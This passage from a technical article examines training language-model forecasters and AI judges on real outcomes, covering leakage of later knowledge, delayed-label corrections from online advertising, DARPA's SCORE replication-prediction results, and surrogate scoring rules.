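Even without the division, the Polymarket model began switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence and leaving words unfinished. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, along with 100,000 automatically generated questions. Their best system combined seven forecasts from a model trained with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline without dividing by the spread. The system scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.215 for the untrained model.

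Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than all of them. Even so, simulated bets of one share per question made $52 on a total cost of $433, after a one-cent charge per trade. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. This suggests that a judge's score could be useful alongside an existing estimate even when it would be a poor replacement for it.

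### Bigger models and open-ended questions

Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the AI company Thinking Machines in March 2026, applies the method to a stronger model with better evidence. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, using evidence that research agents had gathered beforehand. The model described and weighted several scenarios for when the event might happen, and software used these to calculate the probability that it would happen by the date in the question. The reward was the Brier score, which made training steadier than the log score did, perhaps because its penalties are bounded.

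Training raised the model from 38.6 to 45.8 on a rescaled log score, where a constant 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. That was slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best off-the-shelf model in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Without the prepared research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others, and it supplied two of the five forecasts in the best combination of models. Mantic picked that combination using the test questions, so the combination's advantage on new questions would probably be smaller.

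One weakness of yes-or-no questions as training material is that bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, on questions with short free-form answers, usually the name of a person or place. Language models wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and roughly 52,000 remained after filtering. The forecaster gives an answer and a confidence, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the real one.

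When the reward was a Brier score alone, the model had little to gain from guessing when it was unsure, and it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Suppose its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it reports 10% confidence. This version of the Brier score gives 0.19 if the guess is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence gives 0. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raises the average for that guess to 0.11 without changing which confidence maximizes the average reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

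On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the finished model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), none of which involve forecasting. This is the most useful result here for building judges, because it suggests that outcome labels can teach a model something general about when it is likely to be wrong. But the three tests only measure the model's confidence in its own answers, while a judge has to assess someone else's argument.

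*AlphaBet*, from October 2026, includes the search for evidence in training. Its model searches a dated news archive, reads articles and makes separate forecasts of the same event on several dates. The 1,028 training events supplied an average of almost four forecasts each. Training on several dates per event instead of one improved early forecasts the most. The multi-answer Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. However, the extra dates do not increase the number of outcomes, which was also true of the Good Judgment Project's daily scores.

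The team also tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at using it. Other models forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with articles found by the trained model than with those found by the untrained one. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the gain came from turning evidence into a probability. That is encouraging for AI judges, which are usually given their evidence.

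### Errors in automatic labels

Developers let language models resolve the questions because doing it by hand takes too long. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, careful manual resolution took 13 minutes per question even with AI help. At that pace, the 5,120 training questions of *Future-as-Label* would take more than 1,100 hours. The automatic resolver in the first study got 4 of 100 hand-checked questions wrong, and its estimated error rate was 4.9% (95% interval: 1.6% to 9.8%). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for an earlier system.

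Even random label errors change which forecast scores best. Suppose the resolver flips 5% of labels at random. An event with a true chance of 1% then gets a "yes" label 5.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05), and a model trained on those labels learns to predict 5.9%. At a true chance of 50%, the errors cancel out. The same error rate could therefore make a judge overstate the probability of a rare danger almost sixfold while hardly affecting its forecasts of close elections.

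### How later knowledge leaks in

A more serious objection is that the model may have had access to the answer through leakage, which occurs when information from after the prediction date reaches the forecaster. Leakage inflates test scores, and it does more lasting damage in training because the model is rewarded for finding the answer in the text it reads instead of learning to predict.

Search engines are one source of leaks, because web pages keep changing after their publication date and date filters often miss the changes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions with Google's filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With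 DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Leaks can improve scores a lot. On 93 questions whose answers appeared on some page, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer itself. The researchers picked those questions because their answers had leaked, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. Commercial search services for AI systems have the same problem. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that the date filter of one such service, Exa, lets through pages that have no date, which make up 61% of its results. The Polymarket experiment got its headlines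 from Exa. Turtel and colleagues had another model screen the test questions for leaks but describe no such screening for the training questions.

A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The institute became famous only after the pandemic began, so its prominence in the results is a clue that the pandemic was coming.

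When a language model writes a question from an article about an event, the wording can give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training a forecasting model on the unedited questions made its forecasts worse, while training on edited ones improved them. Some leaks are subtler, such as a question in one dataset about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless one had been found there. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

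Selecting questions because they have already resolved can also leak information about their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 uses the question because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to "no". Anyone who knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in ways that made forecasting unnecessary.

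Training on one question can also give a model information about another. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can often infer who won the primary. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Outcomes and research notes from late 2025 could therefore have given the model information about events in that quarter. The gain from 38.6 to 45.8 may still be real, but it would have been much more convincing if the test questions had come from after the last training question.

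### What the safeguards leave open

Replacing live search with a frozen archive prevents later edits to a page from reaching the model. OpenForecaster-8B and *AlphaBet* both use monthly snapshots of news, and Chandak and colleagues also exclude everything from the month before a question resolves. Their archive search still uses a modern language model to rank passages, so the Wuhan problem could remain. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word-matching or older ranking models instead, and accept that the results may be much less relevant.

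Other developers filter the search results with a language model. *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37% of 10,000 sampled results still stated a later fact after such filtering. If a forecaster reads ten results per question and the leaks are spread independently, about 13% of questions would have at least one. Filtering can also make the evidence better than it was at the time. If an article first pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the page, so the evidence no longer includes the misleading version that a real forecaster would have had to deal with.

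The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that neither method affects what is already in the model's weights. Published cutoffs are only approximate, and Qwen3 has no official one. When asked for their cutoff, Qwen3 models usually output October 2023 or June 2024. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested only on events after April 2025, when the developers released the weights, since a frozen model can't contain information about anything later. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* begin in February 2025, so some may have resolved before the weights were released. This is less of a problem for comparing the trained and untrained versions, because both started with the same memorized information, but training may have improved the model's use of what it had partly memorized.

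Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the real outcome from the forecast the model would make without the leak. If that forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1 raises it to 0.7 and cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 0.09.

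The usual check for memorised answers is whether a model scores better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four failed even though they could not have memorised the answers. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so they forecast events soon after it better than later ones. To separate this effect from leakage, researchers need either a precisely known cutoff, where a leak would show up as a sudden jump in error, or a comparable model whose training ended before the test period.

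Restricting a test to questions that would have resolved by now whatever the answer solves the Queen Elizabeth problem. It also rules out most questions with distant deadlines, so this method covers the slowest outcomes least. To be sure nothing has leaked, a developer has to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

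## Training while outcomes are still arriving

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. It gives a model new questions every evening, saves everything the model does, and updates the model once the answers are known.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that nobody could resolve objectively, that have little practical value or that touch on sensitive subjects. This leaves about 2,000 questions on a typical day. The software then groups similar questions and picks 500 with a better balance of subjects.

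At 20:00 the system releases these 500 questions, all of which should resolve the next day. The model has to run at least one Google search before giving a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. The system stores each attempt in full, including the searches and their results. The next evening it looks up the answers and gives each attempt the negative Brier score as its reward. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1, the same as an attempt that was certain and wrong. GRPO then uses the stored attempts to update the model. The update applies only to text the model wrote, and the search results serve only as context.

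Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days, then tested every daily version of each model on the same questions about the following day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. The researchers plot these gains with 95% bootstrap intervals. If 320 of 500 test questions resolved, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of about five percentage points either way. The intervals don't reflect variation between days, because all the test questions came from a single day. When the same team tested six leading AI systems on four consecutive days, every system's score fell sharply on the third.

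In another one-day test, the models answered multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were not part of their training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 13.6 to 34.5 out of 100, and the 3-billion one from 0 to 43.7. But the untrained 3-billion model scored zero mainly because it didn't follow the answer format, and the 4-billion model, which had started highest, fell from 55.0 to 52.1. These results are weak evidence of better forecasting, especially as the researchers had chosen relatively easy questions.

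The models could also search the live web, where bookmakers and prediction markets publish odds. Some of the improvement may come from learning to find those odds, and that skill would be of little use to a judge assessing a new argument.

### Discarding the questions that are still open

Over five days, the system could not retrieve answers to an average of 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time. Government sources often publish a day or more late, and organisers postpone or cancel events. Waiting one more evening cut the unanswered share to 20%. For training, Han and colleagues kept the one-day schedule and discarded the unanswered questions. They admit that this wastes computation and useful training signal, but bias may be a more serious problem.

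Suppose the system releases 100 questions, and the answer to 40 of them will be "yes". News outlets report events but usually not their absence, so by the next evening the system finds answers for 32 of the 40 "yes" questions but only 32 of the 60 "no" questions. If it discards the other 36, half of the remaining questions are "yes", and the model learns a base rate of 50% instead of 40%. If it counts those 36 as "no", the model learns a base rate of 32%.

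A test that discards open questions in the same way would hide the problem. Over all 100 questions, a constant forecast of 40% has a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. Over the 64 questions with answers, the 40% forecast scores 0.26 and the biased 50% forecast scores better, at 0.25. FutureWorld's benchmark allows an extra day for answers to arrive but also excludes questions that are still unresolved.

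Whether FutureWorld's models have this bias depends on how the late answers split between "yes" and "no". If an agency publishes its figures late regardless of what they are, discarding those questions loses data without changing the base rate for questions of that kind. This is probably true of temperature readings but not of questions about whether a company will announce something. More than two-fifths of the missing answers arrive by the second evening, so a developer could easily check by comparing the share of "yes" among them with the share among the answers that arrived on time.

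### A likelihood for open cases

Online advertisers had the same problem years earlier. Many pay only when a click on an advert leads to a conversion, meaning a purchase or another agreed action, which may come weeks later. A click that has not yet led to a conversion may lead to one later or not at all. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) addresses this by training two models together. One predicts the probability that a click will ever convert, and the other predicts how long the conversion will take.

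Chapelle's model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. With a rate of λ per day, the average delay is 1/λ days, and a fraction exp(−λe) of the eventual conversions is still to come e days after the click. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, explain that a case can be open for two reasons. Either the user will never convert, which has probability 1 − p, or the user will convert later than e. The likelihoods are therefore:

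- for a case still open after time e, 1 − p + p·exp(−λe)
- for a case that converted after delay d, p·λ·exp(−λd)

Training adjusts p and λ, both of which can depend on the advert and the user, to make the recorded cases as likely as possible. Here is how the numbers develop if 4% of clicks eventually convert and the average delay is 10 days:

| Days since click | Share of conversions that have arrived | Observed conversion rate | Chance that an open case will still convert |
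|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 14 | 75% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 95% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

An advertiser who checks after seven days sees a conversion rate of 2%. Since only about half of the conversions have arrived by then, the true rate is about 4%.

The formula also gradually turns an open case into a negative. Just after the click, exp(−λe) is 1, so the likelihood is 1 whatever p is, and the case has no effect on training. After a long wait, the likelihood approaches 1 − p, the likelihood of an ordinary negative.

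Forecasting questions differ slightly because a "no" can also arrive, for example through an official statement. If a fraction F₁ of the "yes" answers and F₀ of the "no" answers have arrived, an open question has a likelihood of p(1 − F₁) + (1 − p)(1 − F₀). In the example with 100 questions, F₁ is 0.8 and F₀ is about 0.53, and 8 of the 36 open questions are really "yes". When F₁ and F₀ are equal, the likelihood no longer depends on p, so discarding the open questions does no harm.

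FutureWorld could use a simpler version of the correction. It could multiply p by F₁ to get the chance that a "yes" has arrived by now, then score that chance against whether one has, instead of scoring p against the final answer. In the example, 32 of the 100 questions have a "yes" by the next evening. The best constant forecast then satisfies 0.8p = 0.32, so p is 40%, the true base rate. This method uses every question, and the honest probability still gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, as long as the estimate of F₁ is right.

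### Reweighting the labels

Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, avoid assuming a shape for the delays. They train on the current labels but weight each case. With the 4% rate and the seven-day window, a conversion gets a weight of about 2, because half of the conversions are still missing. An open click gets a weight of 0.98, because about 2% of open clicks will still convert. Among 10,000 clicks, 201 conversions then count as 400 and 9,799 open clicks count as 9,600, which restores the true rate.

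The weights have to be estimated, since nobody yet knows which open clicks will convert. Yasui and colleagues do this by treating an earlier date as the present. They already know which clicks made before that date converted after it, so they can train two further models to predict the weights from a click's age and features. These models can learn patterns that an exponential curve misses, such as people shopping at certain hours of the day.

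Ktena and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, used weights in a system that doesn't wait for outcomes. It records every advert as a negative immediately and adds a positive example if the user later clicks. If 40 of 100 forecasting questions resolved "yes", this method would eventually produce 100 negatives and 40 positives, and a model trained on these without correction would learn a base rate of 40/140, or 29%. The correction is simple because dividing the 40 positives by the 100 original questions gives the right rate of 40%.

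Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* reports a live test in which revenue per thousand queries was 37% higher with Chapelle's method than with no correction, and about 55% higher with two importance-weighted methods. These are a company's figures for its own product, and which method works best depends on the setting. Ktena and colleagues found that Chapelle's method worked best on a public dataset with a simple linear model.

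### Choosing a waiting window

A developer who waits longer gets more accurate labels, but the cases are older by the time the model learns from them. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day, and an advertiser who waited two weeks would still miss 13%. By then new campaigns would have started, and Yasui and colleagues cite a figure of 11.3% for these campaigns' share of traffic. Twitter's engineers found that even a five-minute delay in updating their model could seriously harm its performance.

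Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) call this choice between accurate labels and fresh data a dilemma, and their method uses importance weights that account for how long each case has been observed. Even with a perfect correction, a short window leaves fewer conversions to learn from. Among 1,000 clicks with a true conversion rate of 4%, about 20 convert within seven days. Doubling that gives an estimate of 40, with a standard error of about 9. Only about 4 convert within one day, and multiplying by ten gives the same estimate with a standard error of about 20. If the advertiser waits for all the conversions, the standard error is about 6.

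The best window therefore depends on how quickly answers arrive compared with how quickly the questions change. For FutureWorld, waiting a second evening would cut the missing answers by almost half and make the training data one day older. That looks worthwhile, although a longer wait would also mean that the stored attempts came from an older version of the model.

A developer can also train straight away and revise the model when late outcomes arrive. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimate how the model's parameters would have differed if the new data had been available during training, then adjust them directly instead of retraining from scratch.

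*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a newer approach, uses a short window and a long one together. The conversion rate after one hour equals the 30-day rate multiplied by the share of conversions that arrive within an hour, so one-hour labels alone can't show whether a low rate means that few people will buy or that buyers are slow. TWICE uses the one-hour labels to train the model that predicts the 30-day rate, and uses later conversions only to train the model of delays.

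The delays of newly arrived conversions can give a misleading picture of how long conversions usually take. Suppose half of all conversions take one day and half take ten, and an advertiser had 1,000 clicks ten days ago but 3,000 yesterday. If clicks on both days are equally likely to convert, three-quarters of today's conversions will have taken one day, although only half of all conversions are that fast. Li and colleagues correct for this using the number of conversions they expected from each earlier group of clicks. An AI developer who steadily increased the number of questions per day would need the same correction.

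They also compared their method with the older ones on Criteo's data and on a much larger industrial dataset. The table shows log loss (the negative of the log score) on a scale where 0% is the result for a model that treats every click whose outcome is still unknown after an hour as a negative, and 100% is the result for a model trained on the final 30-day labels, which a real system wouldn't have in time.

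| Method | Share of the gap closed, Criteo | Share of the gap closed, industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle | 24% | 5% |
| Yasui and colleagues | 43% | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues | 54% | 39% |
| Ding and colleagues | 68% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues | 90% | 90% |

The team that designed the winning method also ran this comparison, so the method's lead may be smaller elsewhere. A live test on the video platform Kwai is more convincing. For eight days, it compared the method with the platform's existing model on 10% of traffic. The existing model already used weights similar to those of Yasui and colleagues. The team waited 30 days for the last outcomes before calculating the results. Conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990, which removed most of the remaining underprediction.

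### When the correction fails

All these methods need a good estimate of how many outcomes are still to come. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that nobody knew how well Chapelle's estimator would perform if delays weren't exponentially distributed. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) points out that real delays often aren't, and estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data.

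Assuming the wrong shape for the delay curve can cause a sizeable error. Suppose half of the conversions come almost immediately and the other half take 20 days on average, so the overall average is still 10 days. After seven days, about 65% of conversions will have arrived. An advertiser who assumes an exponential curve with a 10-day average expects only 50%, and so estimates a conversion rate of 5.1% when the true rate is 4%.

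A flexible curve doesn't help if the delay depends on something the delay model leaves out. For example, a judge might score two equally common types of research plan, ordinary and ambitious, that both succeed 40% of the time. After a year, 80% of the ordinary successes have been reported, compared with 20% of the ambitious ones. If the delay model doesn't distinguish the two types, it will estimate that 50% of successes have been reported for each. The judge will then learn a success rate of 64% for ordinary plans and 16% for ambitious ones. A policy trained to maximize this judge's scores would learn to propose plans that succeed quickly.

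If the delay model is given every detail of each case, no two cases are alike and there is nothing to compare them with. Li and colleagues group clicks by ten broad characteristics, such as the type of advertiser and the device. Doubling the number to twenty hardly improved their predictions. It is less clear which characteristics of a research plan or an argument would help a developer predict how long its outcome will take.

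The formulas also assume that an answer is final once it arrives. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with shoppers who buy something and later ask for a refund, which turns a positive label into a negative one after a second delay. AI judges would have similar trouble with court rulings overturned on appeal or published results later retracted. Some answers never arrive, either because the event is cancelled or because the judge's own verdict stops a plan from going ahead.

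Delays longer than the available records are the hardest case. Suppose either that 4% of clicks convert with an average delay of 10 days, or that 40% convert with an average delay of 100 days. After one day, the observed rates are 0.38% and 0.40%, and telling them apart would take a very large number of clicks. After 30 days, the rates are clearly different, at 3.8% and 10.4%. With only one day of records, any estimate of the eventual rate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the delays.

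Yasui and colleagues' weights have a related limitation. Estimating them requires a pretend date followed by enough time for nearly all the conversions to arrive. The date also can't be too recent, because that would leave too few cases for the estimate. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes datasets in which every conversion arrives within a day, so a pretend date set in proportion to that delay would be only a few hours back, which is too recent.

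Li and colleagues avoid very long delays by counting only conversions within 30 days. Similarly, a developer could ask whether another laboratory will confirm a result within two years, rather than ever. The developer can answer this question from the available records, but the judge also learns to treat a result confirmed in the third year as a failure. The alternative is to train on an early indicator, which must reliably predict the later outcome.

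## Predicting which studies replicate: the SCORE programme

In 2019 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, began the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme to find out whether people or machines could predict which published findings would hold up. Adam Russell, the official who proposed it, imagined a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). Judges scored claims from thousands of social science papers while other researchers repeated a small share of the studies with new data. The main results came out in April 2026. The judges assessed other people's claims and the evidence for them, which is closer to an AI judge's job than forecasting an election is.

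### From 3,900 papers to 164

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, organised the replications. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers worked on the project. They took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to criminology. Of these papers, 1,500 were eligible for replication. The teams started replicating 198 and finished 164, about 4% of the original 3,900.

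The early selection was random, but the final choice depended on cost, access to data and finding a willing researcher with the right skills. Psychology's share of the papers rose from 24% to 35%, while political science's fell from 14% to 9%. The outcome labels therefore come disproportionately from studies that are easy to repeat, and a judge's accuracy on them may not carry over to the other 96% of papers.

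*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that rule, 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims. If each paper counts equally, so that one with three successes out of four claims counts as 0.75, the total is 80.8 of 164 papers, or 49.3%. The right base rate for a judge depends on whether it scores claims or papers.

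### Why "replicated" is itself a judgement

Before repeating a study, researchers have to decide which of its features matter. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The choice depends on what the original claim was about. If the two studies get different results, critics can reasonably say that the second one tested something else.

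Researchers have to decide how close the results must be to count as a replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, though not every criterion suited every paper, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. The most lenient criterion pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The strictest requires the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, so a replication that finds a much larger effect also fails. The median correlation between the results of any two criteria was only 0.51.

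Forecasters in SCORE predicted whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This resolution rule is clear, but a "no" doesn't mean that the original claim was false. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, which takes about 330 participants for a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with that many participants has only about a 44% chance of a significant result, so this real but smaller effect would get the label "not replicated" more than half the time.

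SCORE teams also reran the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, and 74% gave at least approximately the same result. These reruns are quicker than replications because they need no new data. But according to the Center for Open Science, the programme's various measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a developer could not use a successful rerun as a substitute label for a successful replication.

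### How well people predicted

Two groups of human judges worked independently. In Replication Markets, participants first answered a survey about each claim and then traded contracts on whether it would replicate. In repliCATS, participants judged a claim, discussed it as a group and judged it again, and the organisers combined their answers mathematically. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* covers 4,000 claims and includes participants' scores and written reasons.

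The Center for Open Science gives the two projects' success rates as 76% and 78% by their best-performing measures. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report medians of 73% for Replication Markets, with a range of 68% to 76%, and 68% for repliCATS, with a range of 59% to 78%. Both projects had a median AUC of 0.76. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.)

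The projects had scored some 3,000 papers, but this test used only 37 replications, so 73% is 27 right answers and 68% is 25. The 95% margin on either figure is about 15 points each way, which is too wide to tell which group was better. The best results are also likely to overstate the judges' accuracy. repliCATS had 38 methods of combining its answers, and if the best one is chosen after the outcomes are known, some of its lead will be luck. The New York Times mentions a larger test of 132 replications, in which experts were right about three-quarters of the time. A sample of that size would roughly halve the margin.

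Earlier studies found much the same accuracy. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects with 103 replications and found that markets had been right on 73% of them. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought 80% to 90% should be possible. One reason he gave, in the blog post *Predicting replicability* (2021), was that the earlier markets were one-off events in which traders got no feedback. But outcomes in SCORE took a year or more to arrive, so its traders got little feedback either.

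Much of this accuracy may come from the studies' p-values. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that a rule of trusting results with a p-value below 0.005 predicted replication nearly as well as the markets did. The blog promotes a related statistical index of its own, but its comparison suggests a simple baseline that any trained judge should have to beat.

### Three systems trained on human assessments

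SCORE also funded three automated systems. A team at Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which bots trade with each other. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Together, the systems used features of the papers, knowledge graphs and the structure of the papers' arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that the systems were designed to predict human experts' assessments. The systems' scores modestly matched the distribution of human judgements but did not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

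Human assessments were an obvious stand-in for outcomes because people had scored thousands of claims and replications existed for very few. A system that copied the human scores perfectly would be as accurate as the humans, but an imperfect copy loses much of that accuracy. Suppose people are right on 73% of claims and a system agrees with their verdict on 65%, with its disagreements unrelated to the truth. The system will then be right on 0.65 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.27, or 57%, of claims. With 100 test claims, the margin of error is about ten points, so this system would be hard to distinguish from random guessing. A system can also match the average and spread of human scores without giving the high scores to the right claims.

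Weak imitation of the human assessments could by itself explain the failure, so the failure is not good evidence that they are a bad training target. An experiment would settle the question if it trained the same system twice, once on human assessments and once on replication outcomes, and tested both versions on the same claims.

Some evidence suggests that real outcomes can work as labels. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on the results of four replication projects. In a preregistered test on new studies, the models were right 71% of the time, with an AUC of 0.73. The useful features were basic, such as sample size, effect size and whether the claim concerned a single variable or an interaction between two.

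### Bots and people in one market

Real outcomes helped the bots much less in a later Penn State experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained bots on 402 replication outcomes. Each bot represents one past study. When a new paper has similar features, the bot buys "will replicate" contracts if its own study replicated and "will not replicate" contracts if it didn't. Profitable bots reproduce with small mutations, and the others die out.

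In April 2023 the researchers ran markets on 30 SCORE claims whose replication results were not yet public. In the hybrid markets, bots traded for 12 hours alongside researchers from the relevant field, who had read the papers. Fifteen of the claims also had a market with only human traders.

With bots alone, every one of the 30 prices closed between 61 and 76 cents on a contract paying $1. The bots therefore predicted that everything would replicate, and were right on the 17 claims that did. The hybrid markets were right on 16. The human markets were right on 9 of their 15, counting any price above 50 cents as a "yes". (The paper lists a tenth as correct, but that contract closed at 23 cents and the claim replicated.)

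Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the bots, with marketing and education as exceptions. They compare the two by mean absolute error, |p − y|, which was 0.454 for the hybrid markets and 0.470 for the bots. This is not a proper scoring rule, and a market that priced every claim at $1 would have scored 0.433, better than both. Brier scores calculated from the closing prices are 0.246 for the hybrid markets and 0.249 for the bots. A constant forecast of 57%, the share of these claims that replicated, would also have scored 0.246. Five claims per field are too few to tell in which fields adding people improves the forecasts.

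So switching from human assessments to real outcomes is not enough by itself. Of the bots' 402 labels, 252 came from psychology, eight from sociology, six from political science and five from education, so the bots had almost nothing to learn from in the last three fields.

### Paying people before the outcomes arrive

Replication Markets had to motivate people to score about 3,000 claims when only about 250 were due for replication. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) write in *Replication Markets* that, with ordinary market payments, traders might concentrate on claims that looked likely to be chosen for replication, and even the winners would wait a year for their money.

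Decision markets offer a fairly simple answer to the first difficulty. If each claim has a known chance of being chosen, the market can divide the payoffs on chosen claims by that chance. With a 5% chance, a bet pays 20 times as much if the claim is chosen and nothing otherwise, so every claim is worth the same effort on average.

For the second, the organisers gave monthly prizes for the surveys, using the surrogate scoring rules, which score people against their peers. Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the prizes began, although other changes could have contributed.

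### Deriving the surrogate score

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with a noisy reference z that stands in for the unknown outcome y. Its error rates are e1 = P(z=0|y=1) when the true outcome is "yes" and e0 = P(z=1|y=0) when it is "no". S(p,y) is an ordinary proper score, such as the Brier score, for a forecast p.

The aim is to find a score A for when z is 1 and a score B for when z is 0, so that the noise cancels on average. If y is 1, the forecaster gets A with probability 1 − e1 and B with probability e1. If y is 0, the forecaster gets A with probability e0 and B with probability 1 − e0. The averages should equal the true scores:

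- (1 − e1)·A + e1·B = S(p,1)
- e0·A + (1 − e0)·B = S(p,0)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e0 and the second by e1, then subtracting, removes B. The same approach removes A. The solution is:

- A = [(1 − e0)·S(p,1) − e1·S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
- B = [(1 − e1)·S(p,0) − e0·S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

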